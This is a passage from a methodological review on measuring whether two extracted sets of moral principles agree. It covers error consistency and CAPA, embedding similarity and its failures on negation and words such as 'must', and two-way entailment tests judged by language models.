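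### Agreement in mistakes

If the probes have recorded verdicts, a researcher can check whether two sets go wrong on the same cases. Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency for this purpose, in order to find out whether image classifiers and people make the same mistakes. It uses the formula for kappa but calculates chance agreement from the accuracies:

c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose both sets are 90 per cent accurate. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the sets agree on 0.88 of the cases, error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. On 200 cases, each set makes 20 mistakes, and they share eight of them, where independent sets would share about two. The raw agreement of 0.88 comes mostly from the 168 cases that both sets get right, which are weak evidence of whether the sets work in the same way.

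Two extracted sets can lead to the same mistake without sharing a principle. The recorded verdict may be an error, or the model applying the principles may be so strongly biased toward one verdict that it overrides both sets. An irrelevant control set, like the one about cats and dogs that Henneking and Beger used, helps to distinguish these causes from a shared principle. If the model misses the same cases with the control set, the overlap is no evidence that the two extracted sets share anything.

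Error consistency is uninformative when either set makes no mistakes. Klein and colleagues prove that it is 0 when exactly one set is perfect, however accurate the other is, and undefined when both are. On the four recorded lies, P and Q are both perfect, so their score is undefined. P and P-minus score 0, although they agree on three of the four.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend the measure to use probabilities. An applying model may be 99 per cent confident that a lie is wrong under P and only 51 per cent confident under Q. Counting verdicts treats this as full agreement. Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), replaces each match with the probability that the two verdicts would match if the model drew both at random according to its confidence. For two-way verdicts,

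c_obs = average over cases of [p₁(wrong) · p₂(wrong) + p₁(permissible) · p₂(permissible)]

c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities under the two sets, and m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities it gives to the recorded verdicts. If every probability is 0 or 1, CAPA equals error consistency. With three or more possible verdicts, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas error consistency counts them as a match.

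Goel and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models that answer two questions. The first model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second gives it 0.7 and 0.6, so both models choose it both times. The first option is correct for only one question, so the models make the same mistake and error consistency is 1.00. Because they never choose the other option, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, which makes kappa undefined (Goel and colleagues list it as 0.00). CAPA is 0.21.

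Two identical principle sets can score below 1 on CAPA. If the applying model gives the recorded verdict a probability of 0.7 on every case under both sets, then c_obs and c_exp are both 0.58 and CAPA is 0. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the top answers always match and kappa is 1, but CAPA is −0.128. A researcher should therefore compare the CAPA of two sets with the score that each set gets against itself. CAPA also needs recorded verdicts for its chance term. For probes without them, Goel and colleagues describe a version of kappa that uses the average probability of each verdict.

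### Where the probes come from

How to interpret a score depends on how the researcher found the cases. Held-out cases are recorded cases that were left out of the extraction run. They come with verdicts, so the researcher can calculate accuracy, error consistency and CAPA. But they usually have the same gaps as the original record. If the record contains only lies that were both protective and welcome, or neither, P and Q will match on the held-out cases too.

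Random new cases from the setting in which people will use the principles rarely have recorded verdicts. They do show how often the choice between two sets would matter there. Suppose P and P* give the same verdict on all of n random probes. If their true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of n matches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

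p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 200 matching probes, the sets disagree on at most about 1.5 per cent of such cases. Medical researchers use this bound for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the derivation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 per cent, and bringing the bound below 1 per cent takes 299 prompts without a harmful answer.

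The bound holds only for independent random draws, and only for the kind of case sampled. Two hundred variations on one story about a surprise party provide much less evidence than 200 independent probes. The extraction data can't support the bound, because the procedure selected P and Q for fitting those verdicts. Even if the four recorded lies had been random probes, four matches would still allow disagreement on up to 53 per cent of lies. Rare cases may also be the ones that matter most, and a sample of everyday lies will hardly ever include one like lying to a murderer at the door.

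Researchers can also search for cases on which two sets give different verdicts. Suppose they screen 1,000 lies and find 60 such cases. The sets agree on none of the 60, by construction, and on 94 per cent of the full 1,000, so only the second figure estimates how often they differ. Reading the 60 shows what the disagreement is about. But if the model applying the principles is noisy, some of the 60 will be due to noise, so researchers should have the model judge them again and discard the differences that don't recur.

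### Counting silence

Some sets give no verdict on some probes, and forcing an answer distorts the score. If the applying model has to answer "wrong" or "permissible", it supplies its own verdict, usually the same one for both sets, which inflates agreement. Choosing at random when neither set gives a verdict lowers agreement, because it creates disagreements that aren't in the principles.

Clifford and colleagues let the model answer "not applicable" and calculate two figures. Coverage agreement is the share of cases on which two readings agree about whether a principle applies. Vote agreement is the share of matching votes among the cases where the principle applies on both readings. They use these figures to compare models reading a single principle, but the figures can also be used to compare two sets of principles. For example, if P-plus is P with an added principle about promises, and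 80 of 200 probes concern promises, coverage agreement is 60 per cent and vote agreement is 100 per cent. These figures correctly show that P-plus covers more cases than P and that the two sets never conflict.

A single agreement score can be reported with limits that allow for missing answers. Athreya and Malladi leave out unreadable answers, and note that the score then estimates the rate of matches among answered cases rather than all cases. If a share s is missing and the sets agree on a share B of the rest, agreement on all cases lies between (1 − s)B and (1 − s)B + s. For P and P-plus, that range is 60 to 100 per cent. With 5 per cent missing, the limits are only 5 percentage points apart, so how the missing answers are treated makes little difference.

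Three kinds of non-answer should be counted separately. The first is silence, when neither set covers the case. If this counts as agreement, a researcher could push the score towards 100 per cent by adding probes on topics neither set covers, such as parking. The second is indecision, when principles within a set pull in opposite directions. The "not applicable" votes of Clifford and colleagues include such ties as well as silence, so they don't separate the two. The third is a failure of the applying model, when it refuses to discuss a case or returns garbled text, which isn't evidence about either set.

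### Repeat agreement

The researcher has the applying model judge every probe at least twice under each set to find the repeat agreement of P and of Q, which is how often verdicts under the same set match. If P and Q agree on 80 per cent of cases, that is strong evidence of a difference between them when the repeats match on 99 per cent, but no sign of one when the repeats also match on 80 per cent.

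A simple model shows how to correct for noise. Suppose each application has the same small chance of reversing a set's proper verdict, independently on every case. Let r be the repeat agreement and d the share of cases on which the sets really differ. On cases where they don't differ, the verdicts match with probability r. On the others they match only if exactly one of them is reversed, which has probability 1 − r. So the expected agreement is

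A = (1 − d)r + d(1 − r), which gives d = (r − A) / (2r − 1)

With a repeat agreement of 0.90 and an observed agreement of 0.80, the corrected rate of disagreement between the sets is 12.5 per cent rather than 20. This correction is rough because verdicts on borderline cases are noisier in practice. Judging each probe several times gives more detail. If P yields "wrong" and Q yields "permissible" all five times, the case separates them. If the verdicts under each set split three to two, in opposite directions, the case provides almost no evidence that the sets differ.

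Corrected scores need a baseline too. Athreya and Malladi compare each vision model's error consistency with people to the average between pairs of people, which was only 0.489, rather than to 1. Mishra and colleagues put the same questions to eight models in 20 languages. A model was generally more consistent with itself across languages than with other models in the same language, as measured by CAPA. Translation changes a question's words but is meant to keep its content, so a model's consistency with itself across languages shows how much a change of words alone can change its answers.

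Something similar would improve the baseline for principles. At settings that remove randomness, a model may repeat an arbitrary answer, which makes repeat agreement look perfect. The researcher can vary details that shouldn't matter between passes, such as the phrasing of the instructions or the order of the principles (unless that order sets their priority). However, repeats can't reveal a consistent quirk in how the model interprets a principle. If it always counts financial ruin as "serious harm", its verdicts will agree every time. Only a different applying model, which may interpret the phrase more narrowly, would show how much the verdicts depend on that interpretation.

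## Tests of text and embedding similarity

Measuring verdict agreement requires probe cases, a model to apply the principles to them, and several rounds of judging. A program can compare the wording of two principle sets in seconds without any of these. Several recent studies have tested whether the resulting similarity scores track meaning, but they used news sentences, instructions and privacy policies rather than moral principles.

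### Counting shared words

The simplest score is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words that occur in either:

J(A,B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

P ("Lying is wrong, unless it is needed to prevent serious harm") contains ten different words. P-minus, which has "even if" in place of "unless", contains eleven. They share nine of the twelve different words that appear in either, so their word overlap is 0.75. The table compares P with each of the other principles, using the four recorded lies plus the surprise party and the murderer.

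| Compared with P | Jaccard index | Same verdict as P |
|---|---|---|
| P-minus | 0.75 | 4 of 6 lies |
| Q | 0.25 | 4 of 6 lies |
| P* | 0 | 6 of 6 lies |

P* is the only one that always agrees with P, and it has the lowest score. The index also ignores word order, so "Put honesty before kindness" and "Put kindness before honesty" get a perfect score of 1. Counting short sequences of words would detect that swap, but P* would still score zero.

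### Cosine similarity

Embeddings are supposed to solve the problem of synonyms. Developers train the embedding model on large numbers of related texts, so that "lying" and "telling falsehoods" end up with similar lists of numbers. The usual score for two such lists u and v, each with D numbers, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u,v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_Dv_D) / (√(u₁² + … + u_D²) · √(v₁² + … + v_D²))

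The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12)/(5 · 5) = 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have about 1,000 to 4,000 numbers.

The formula gives the same result if u and v are swapped, so it can't capture one-way entailment, such as P-plus entailing P. It also sums over the whole embedding, so many terms that reflect the topic can outweigh a few that reflect a negation.

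The scale of cosine similarity differs between embedding models. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight recent models on English sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs that people considered nearly unrelated, most models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8, but models in the E5 family gave scores between 0.6 and 1. A cosine of 0.75 could therefore mean a good match in one model and no match in another.

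### From single principles to whole sets

These scores compare one principle with another, so a researcher who wants a score for two sets has to combine them. Suppose each run returned three principles, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

One-to-one matching gives each principle a single partner and averages the scores of the pairs. The best of the six possible matchings pairs A1 with B2 (0.8), A2 with B1 (0.85) and A3 with B3 (0.6), for an average of 0.75. Taking the highest available score first can miss the best matching. Here it pairs A1 with B1 (0.9), then A3 with B3 (0.6), and leaves A2, which has no good alternative to B1, with B2 (0.2). The average is then only 0.57. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best matching without trying them all, which matters because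 ten principles a side allow over 3.6 million matchings.

Even the best one-to-one matching fails when one principle combines two from the other set. Suppose set R contains only the principle "Neither lie nor break a promise, unless only doing so will prevent serious harm." R requires the same as P-plus, which has separate principles for lies and promises. If R's principle scores 0.8 with each of them, the matching can use only one of the pairs. Counting the leftover principle as zero gives an average of 0.4, even though the two sets have the same content.

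The researcher could instead let R match both, which restores the 0.8. But then a set consisting of P and P*, which never mentions promises, might score just as high against R, because P* resembles R about as much as P does.

Matching also does not account for priority. If two runs return "Do not lie" and "Protect people from serious harm" ranked in opposite orders, the sets get a perfect score of 1 but lead to opposite verdicts on the lie about the pills.

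### Why "unless", "only" and "may" matter so much

A moral principle usually names a kind of act, gives a verdict on it and states a condition. Principles from two runs on the same verdicts concern the same acts, so they tend to share a topic. Any differences tend to be in the condition or the strength of the verdict, which English often expresses in one or two short words. The next table compares four sentences with "You may lie to protect a friend."

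| Sentence | Change in content | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| You may lie only to protect a friend. | forbids all other lies | 0.88 |
| You may not lie to protect a friend. | forbids what was permitted | 0.88 |
| You must lie to protect a friend. | turns a permission into a duty | 0.75 |
| Deceiving people is fine when it keeps a friend safe. | almost none | 0.13 |

These words matter more in principles, where "may" is often the verdict, than in most writing. In a news report, "may" usually expresses a possibility, and a reader who misses it still knows what the report is about.

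### Tests with negated sentences

Cosine scores make the same kind of mistake as word counts, though less often. In one of Cao's examples, people rated the similarity between "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", at 0.96 out of 1. The embedding model gte-base-en-v1.5 scored the paraphrase at 0.82 and a simple negation of the original at 0.94. Of the nine models Cao tried on this example, eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and one scored both at 0.95.

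The polar bear sentence is a hard case. Across all close paraphrases (pairs that people rated 0.8 or higher), the eight main models ranked the paraphrase above the negation 77 per cent of the time on average. For looser paraphrases, rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation ranked higher in 52 per cent of cases. Two runs produce their principles independently, so principles with the same content will often be only loose paraphrases of each other, and the results for looser paraphrases are probably the better guide to how well the models would compare them.

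Cao also used a harder test, in which the model has to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates. The paraphrase may drop a "not" and replace a word with its opposite, so that "not open" becomes "closed". The eight models averaged 59 per cent, and two older models averaged 33 per cent, the same as guessing.

Embedding models also have trouble with hedging. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared several sentences with "Global warming is real." MPNet, a widely used embedding model, rated "Global warming is a hoax" as more similar (0.81) than "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

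Using embedding similarity to judge whether one text entails or contradicts another also works poorly. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting*, used embeddings to classify pairs of medical texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. This method classified 23 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 90 per cent for a language model trained for the task.

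### Holding the wording constant

Tests like these can make embeddings look worse than they are. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing nearly all of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports an average word overlap with the original (Jaccard index) of about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements. On a test built from such pairs, any score that responds to wording will therefore seem to get meaning backwards.

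Frias therefore built a balanced test of 80 pairs. Each original sentence is paired with variants that agree with it in similar words, agree in different words, disagree in similar words and disagree in different words. The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair scores higher than a randomly chosen disagreeing one. Guessing would give 0.5.

When Frias imitated the natural pattern, all nine embedding set-ups scored 0.04 or lower, so they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. When the wording was balanced, they scored between 0.44 and 0.82. The best two scored 0.79 to 0.90 at telling a complete reversal from a paraphrase that kept as many of the original words. The individual figures are rough because there were only ten pairs of each type, but some embeddings clearly contain information about reversals.

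That information is harder to use in practice because the wording of real pairs isn't balanced. Frias also examined a working program that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning and raises an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, since none scored below 0.83. One edit that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. Combining cosine with word overlap gave a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one set of instructions but only 0.53, close to guessing, on another set written separately.

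The program did worst on changes of "must" to "should", with an AUROC of 0 on one set of instructions and 0.125 on the other. It did nearly as badly on changes of quantity. On plain negation it scored 0.43 and 0.44, close to chance. Its weakness on "must" and "should" is a problem for comparing moral principles, because the difference between a duty and a recommendation is often the point at issue.

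When principles are extracted from verdicts, nobody produces the second set by editing the first, so near-copies with one decisive change, like P-minus, may be less common than in Frias's instructions. Rival principles like P and Q, which begin alike but state different exceptions, are probably more common. None of these studies tested such pairs.

### Contradictions in unlike words

The errors described so far make texts that disagree look alike. A researcher can also miss a disagreement because the texts look too different to be worth comparing. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) searched privacy policies for contradictions, such as a promise not to sell personal data in one section and a description of disclosures to advertisers in another. Language models split each policy into short statements, an entailment classifier flagged pairs that seemed to conflict, and a panel of three language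 models voted on the flagged pairs.

In the first run, the panel saw only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5. Brackin later repeated the search with different models and had the panel judge every flagged pair. In 115 policies from 2015, the panel confirmed 12.8 per cent of the pairs below 0.5 (97 of 755) and 13.7 per cent of those at or above it (58 of 422), so 63 per cent of the confirmed contradictions were below the first run's cutoff. In 123 policies from 2026, the panel confirmed 5.6 per cent of the pairs below 0.5 and 8.3 per cent of the rest, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

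Similarity may still be useful for finding contradictions. The classifier had already removed most of the pairs, and cosine similarity might have helped to sort those. In the first run on the 2015 policies, the share of confirmed pairs rose from 11.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 to 19.5 per cent at 0.7. The panel also consisted of language models, and no independent experts have checked its votes.

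Still, the result is a reason not to compare only principles that look alike. "Never deceive a patient" and "Whatever spares a dying person distress is permissible" share almost no words, but they conflict over whether to tell a dying patient a comforting lie. A general permission can contradict a specific ban without mentioning anything the ban mentions.

### Retraining and newer models

Many embeddings seem to contain information about negation, but other information outweighs it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that embed both images and text, adding "not" shifts the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction whatever the concept. The failure to handle negation arises when the embeddings are compared. But the shift can be small. In one of the audio and text models in *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a sound changed the embedding only about an eighth as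 much as replacing it with another sound.

If embeddings contain information that distinguishes paraphrases from negations, giving it more weight should help. Cao calculated how much each number in an embedding helps, on average, to rank a paraphrase above a negation, and weighted the numbers accordingly. Weights learned from 200 examples raised the average score on the test with opposites from 59 to 74 per cent.

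Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet on 248,000 examples, each containing a sentence, a hedged version and a negated version. The training moved the hedged version closer to the original and the negated version further away. The average score over four negation tests rose from 32.1 to 54.2, while the average over 56 general datasets fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1. The search score fell more, from 43.1 to 35.8. In the global warming example, the similarity score fell to 0.39 for the "hoax" sentence and rose to 0.85 for the "no doubt" sentence.

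This training has a drawback for moral principles because it teaches the model that a hedged sentence means nearly the same as the original. The hedge words that Truong and colleagues supplied include "may", "should", "must" and "if", so the retrained model may be better at telling "wrong" from "not wrong" but no better, or even worse, at telling "must" from "may". Their tests wouldn't reveal this, since one of them treats a hedged sentence as a perfect match for the original.

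Some newer models handle negation much better without such changes. On Cao's test with opposites, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, an embedding model built from a language model, scored 82 per cent, and 87 per cent with extra weighting. But two other models built similarly scored only 55 and 59 per cent.

Results are also mixed on NevIR, a benchmark of paired passages that are nearly identical but differ in a negation. Each pair comes with one question per passage, and a model succeeds only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions. Guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and most early models did no better. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that newer embedding models such as GritLM did better than earlier ones, but that training on one negation benchmark didn't reliably improve results on another.

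Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, used the same benchmark to test a search system that relied mainly on a recent Qwen3 embedding model but also used two other search methods. It got only 10.8 per cent of the pairs right. When the language model Qwen3-14B graded each passage against the question, and the original ranking broke ties, the figure rose to 59.0 per cent. Unlike a model that reads both texts together, an embedding model has to compress each one separately, so it can't single out the detail that the comparison depends on.

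A recent embedding model is therefore not guaranteed to be reliable. A researcher can check a model by writing a paraphrase and a small but decisive edit of each of several principles, like P* and P-minus for P, and counting how often the model scores the paraphrase as more similar to the original. It is better if someone else writes the test sentences, since Frias's combined score seemed reliable on one set and failed on the next.

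### What embeddings do well

Embeddings are cheap. Comparing 100 extraction runs of ten principles each takes 1,000 embeddings, from which a computer can quickly calculate the cosines for all 495,000 pairs of principles from different runs. Brackin's panel cost $12.30 for 2,011 pairs, so the same comparison would cost about $3,000 at that rate. Embedding scores are also repeatable, since a model normally gives the same text the same embedding, whereas the repeated votes that Clifford and colleagues collected from a single model often differed.

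Embeddings are also good for finding near-duplicates. All nine set-ups in Frias's test separated close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. Brackin used embeddings to compare the statements that three models had extracted from the same policy. Two statements counted as the same if their cosine was at least 0.7, and Brackin kept those that at least two models had produced. With moral principles, a program should also list the words that differ between two near-duplicates, because a reader can easily spot a change from "unless" to "even if".

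Embeddings can also reveal topics that one set lacks. In Cao's tests, cosine scores correlated at about 0.87 with people's ratings of similarity, which depend mostly on topic. For each principle, the researcher finds the highest score it gets with any principle in the other set. If that score is no higher than those between unrelated principles, the other set may not cover the topic. When the researcher compares P-plus with P, for instance, the principle about promises should stand out for its low score.

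The scores of unrelated principles should come from sets extracted from different verdicts but with the same number of principles, because a longer set has more chances of a high score by accident. Removing stock openings such as "Select the response that" also helps, because they make every pair look more alike. Someone still has to read the principles that stand out, since a general principle such as "Do not betray people's trust" can cover promises without mentioning them.

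## Tests of mutual entailment judged by models and people

A researcher can ask a language model or a person whether one principle follows from another, such as whether "Do not betray people's trust" covers promises. Similarity scores don't measure this. Two sets of principles that follow from each other give the same verdict on every case, so a reliable test of mutual entailment would make probe cases unnecessary, but reliable answers are hard to get.

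### Asking in both directions

Language-processing researchers call this task natural language inference. A judge reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people's labels vary, gives models short definitions: the premise entails the hypothesis if it makes it definitely true, contradicts it if it makes it definitely false, and is neutral if it leaves the matter open. The study also shuffles which letter stands for which label, because models tend to favour certain letters and positions.

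To test whether two texts mean the same, the researcher asks twice, with the texts swapping roles.

| First text as premise | Second text as premise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| entails | entails | equivalent |
| entails | neutral | the first is stronger |
| neutral | entails | the second is stronger |
| neutral | neutral | neither settles the other |
| contradicts | contradicts | opposed |

If one text contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. A judge who answers "contradicts" in only one direction has made a mistake, unless one of the texts contradicts itself. Counting such pairs is an easy way to check the judge.

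Rules need a strict reading because a word such as "may" or "only" can change what they permit or require. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning by language models, instructs its annotators to label only what a contract clause guarantees, not what is plausible. The clause "The company may disclose information to affiliates" is neutral towards the claim that the company must disclose it. A clause that lets only the service provider end an agreement contradicts the claim that either party may end it.

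The next table gives the labels a careful reader would choose for the principles about lying. This reader takes "unless" in its ordinary sense, so that P permits lies that prevent serious harm, and treats "serious harm" and "badly hurt" as the same thing.

| Pair | First as premise | Second as premise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and P* | entails | entails | equivalent |
| P and P-minus | contradicts | contradicts | opposed |
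| P and Q | contradicts | contradicts | opposed |
| P-plus and P | entails | neutral | P-plus is stronger |

The contradiction between P and Q is the hardest of these to notice. P mentions harm and Q mentions acceptance, so their wording does not conflict. A reader sees the conflict only by thinking of a lie that has one feature without the other, such as the lie about the surprise party. A judge who considers only the wording will probably answer "neutral" both times. Those answers correctly imply that P and Q are not equivalent, but they make rival principles look like principles on separate topics. The researcher can reduce this risk by asking the judge to look for a case where the two principles give different verdicts before choosing a label.

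On the stricter reading, where "unless" only limits the prohibition, P-minus entails P, and P and Q become neutral towards each other.

### Why the question concerns whole sets

Comparing principles one at a time can miss an entailment. R, the single principle against both lying and breaking promises, doesn't follow from either principle in P-plus alone, but it follows from the two together. Contradictions can also depend on a combination. Suppose one set contains "Never deceive a patient" and "Never leave a patient's question unanswered". Together they forbid a doctor to keep a grim prognosis from a patient who asks about it, although the first alone would allow silence and the second alone would allow a lie.

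The premise should be a whole set, including the rule for combining its principles. The hypothesis can still be a single principle, because a set entails another set if it entails each of its members. Testing two sets of ten principles in both directions takes 20 questions, and the answers show which principles in each set the other does not entail. If the order of priority matters, the hypothesis has to include it too, for example as "Where these conflict, preventing harm comes first."

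A small error rate on each question can produce a large error rate for the whole test. Suppose two sets of ten principles are equivalent, and the judge answers each of the 20 questions correctly with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 answers are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so a researcher who demands a perfect result would reject nearly two in three equivalent pairs. It makes more sense to report the share of the other set's principles that each set entails, and to compare it with the share for a set and a careful paraphrase of itself.

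### A method for short factual answers

The two-way test became popular as a way to measure how uncertain a model is about a question. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to each question and measured how widely their meanings spread. Their program had to count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer, so it puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. Equivalence is transitive, so the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

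Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large as the judge. It is a small language model trained to assign the three labels to pairs of sentences. They gave it the question along with each answer, since "Paris" on its own isn't a statement and entails nothing. To check the method, they labelled 300 generated answers by hand. The classifier's labels matched theirs 92.7 per cent of the time for TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and 95.5 per cent of the time for CoQA, which contains conversations about a passage of text.

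These are good results for short factual answers, but a moral principle has conditions and exceptions that an answer like "Paris" lacks. Length is also a problem. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses a DeBERTa classifier, and in some runs it cuts each pair of texts to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two sets of ten principles would be several times longer, so a classifier with that limit would judge only fragments of them. A large language model is therefore a better choice for whole sets.

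Even for short answers, the entailment test has no clear advantage over embeddings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared three automatic ways of grouping answers with a person's groupings. One method judged entailment with a language model, another with a trained classifier, and the third grouped embeddings. None was best on all six scores. Any advantage the entailment test has for comparing principles would probably come from the judge reading both texts together.

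### Harmless details and looser rules

The two-way test often fails when one text contains a detail that the other lacks. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives three examples. In one, an answer says that mitochondria produce energy for the cells, and another says that they provide energy to cells "in the body". DeBERTa didn't find entailment in both directions, although the answers' cosine similarity was 0.974. In another, both answers describe mammals as warm-blooded animals with hair, but one adds "like humans and dogs". Grewal and colleagues attribute the failure to this addition, though the answers also differ in whether they mention fur.

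A few examples in brackets add nothing to a claim about all mammals, so a classifier that changes its answer because of them has made an error. Adding "in the body" does slightly narrow the claim about mitochondria, so the classifier is correct to change its answer, even if nobody who asked the question would care. With principles, such narrowing often matters. "Lying to customers is wrong" is only a short phrase longer than "Lying is wrong", but it permits far more.

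Grewal and colleagues propose replacing the entailment method with average cosine similarity between embeddings. On one collection of questions, their measure classed 78 per cent of a Llama model's correct answers as certain, compared with 65 per cent for the entailment method. It also classed more of the wrong answers as certain (26 per cent against 17). The gain may outweigh the extra errors when estimating uncertainty, but using the measure to compare principles would bring back the weaknesses of embeddings with negation and "must".

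Another remedy is to keep entailment but not require it in both directions. In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) used "non-strict semantic equivalence" to score explanations of puzzles against the official solutions. Under the usual form of this rule, two texts match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They rejected an existing score based on shared characters because a random rearrangement of the right characters could get full marks.

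This rule gives the sensible result for the mitochondria example. It also correctly treats P and Q as not equivalent, whether the judge labels them contradictory or neutral. But it counts P-plus as equivalent to P, although P doesn't cover promises. On the stricter reading of "unless", it also counts P-minus as equivalent to P, because P-minus then entails P. One-way entailment between two principle sets is a useful finding, and this rule loses it by reporting equivalence.

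Under the looser rule, two principles can also match a third without matching each other. P-plus matches both P and the principle about promises, but those two are neutral towards each other. A program that compares each text with only one member of a group, as Kuhn and colleagues' program does, could therefore group the same texts differently depending on their order.

*VISTA* (2026), which audits models that process images and text, still requires entailment in both directions but uses a looser test. It asks a small language model whether one answer's core claim covers the other's, and tells it to ignore differences in wording and level of detail. This would be a bad instruction for P and Q, because a model could reasonably take "lying is wrong" as the core claim of both and treat the exceptions as detail.

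### Whether models can tell what follows from a norm

Some entailments are specific to norms, such as the step from "you must" to "you may". Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on these in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote 11 templates for inferences from a single norm, had another model fill in the content, and corrected that content by hand. Some of it agreed with common sense, some contradicted it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some used made-up words. Of the resulting 640 problems, 360 were valid inferences. Another 480 problems combined a general rule with a fact, as in "All first-year students must submit assignments; Mia is a first-year student."

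GPT-4o did best overall. On the single-norm problems it got 84 per cent right without examples, 97 per cent with one solved example of each pattern, and 85 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. On the problems with a rule and a fact, the figures were 78, 92 and 86 per cent. Accuracy differed greatly between patterns. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent on six of the single-norm patterns.

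| Inference | No examples | Solved examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not required to" → "permitted not to" | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| "permitted not to" → "not required to" | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| "not permitted to" → "required not to" | 72 | 90 | 32 |
| "required to" → "permitted to" | 57 | 82 | 78 |
| "not permitted to" → "not required to" | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| "must do A" → "must do A or B" (marked invalid) | 40 | 100 | 100 |

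GPT-4o handled both directions of the equivalence in the top two rows almost perfectly. The third row is more worrying for anyone comparing principles. "You are not permitted to litter" and "It is mandatory not to litter" state the same prohibition, and this is the kind of difference to expect between two extraction runs. GPT-4o accepted such inferences in only 72 per cent of cases without examples, and in 32 per cent when it reasoned step by step. The fourth and fifth rows are logically the same inference, since each is the contrapositive of the other, but without examples GPT-4o accepted one of them much more often.

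Some of these errors are disputes about meaning. Told that people must look after their health, GPT-4o did not infer that they "can choose to" do so, because it interpreted that phrase as meaning they are free not to. Many people would agree. The last row involves a puzzle that the philosopher Alf Ross raised in 1941. In standard deontic logic, the usual formal system for obligation and permission, "You must post the letter" entails "You must post the letter or burn it." Most people reject that inference, and Ozeki and colleagues marked it as invalid. Researchers who ask about entailment between norms should therefore say whether everyday usage or a particular logic decides such cases.

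Content affected the results too. On single-norm problems without solved examples, GPT-4o got 94 per cent right when the content agreed with common sense and 72 per cent when it didn't. Models may judge principles extracted from unusual verdicts less accurately for the same reason. Solved examples helped a lot, but they covered every pattern in the test, so the model may just have matched new problems to them.

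All five models date from 2024, and today's models reason much better, so the error rates are probably out of date. Better reasoning won't settle what "can choose to" means, though. Researchers can test a current model on their own principles by rewording a few without changing the meaning, such as replacing "not permitted to" with "required not to", and checking that the model judges each version to entail the other.

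### The pull of the word "must"

Models can also judge the strength of a norm by its vocabulary. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) tested this with 445 sentences from a collection about duties and 445 everyday sentences that express no obligation. The researchers added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and asked models whether each sentence was deontic (concerned an obligation). For the everyday sentences, adding these words raised GPT-4o's share of yes answers from 2 to 98 per cent. Negated forms such as "must not" had the same effect.

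The question partly explains this result, since even a silly sentence with "must" expresses some kind of requirement. But the extra words affected people's ratings much less. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the words raised people's average rating of everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. Without such words, sentences about duties got 3.11 from people and 0.30 from GPT-4o.

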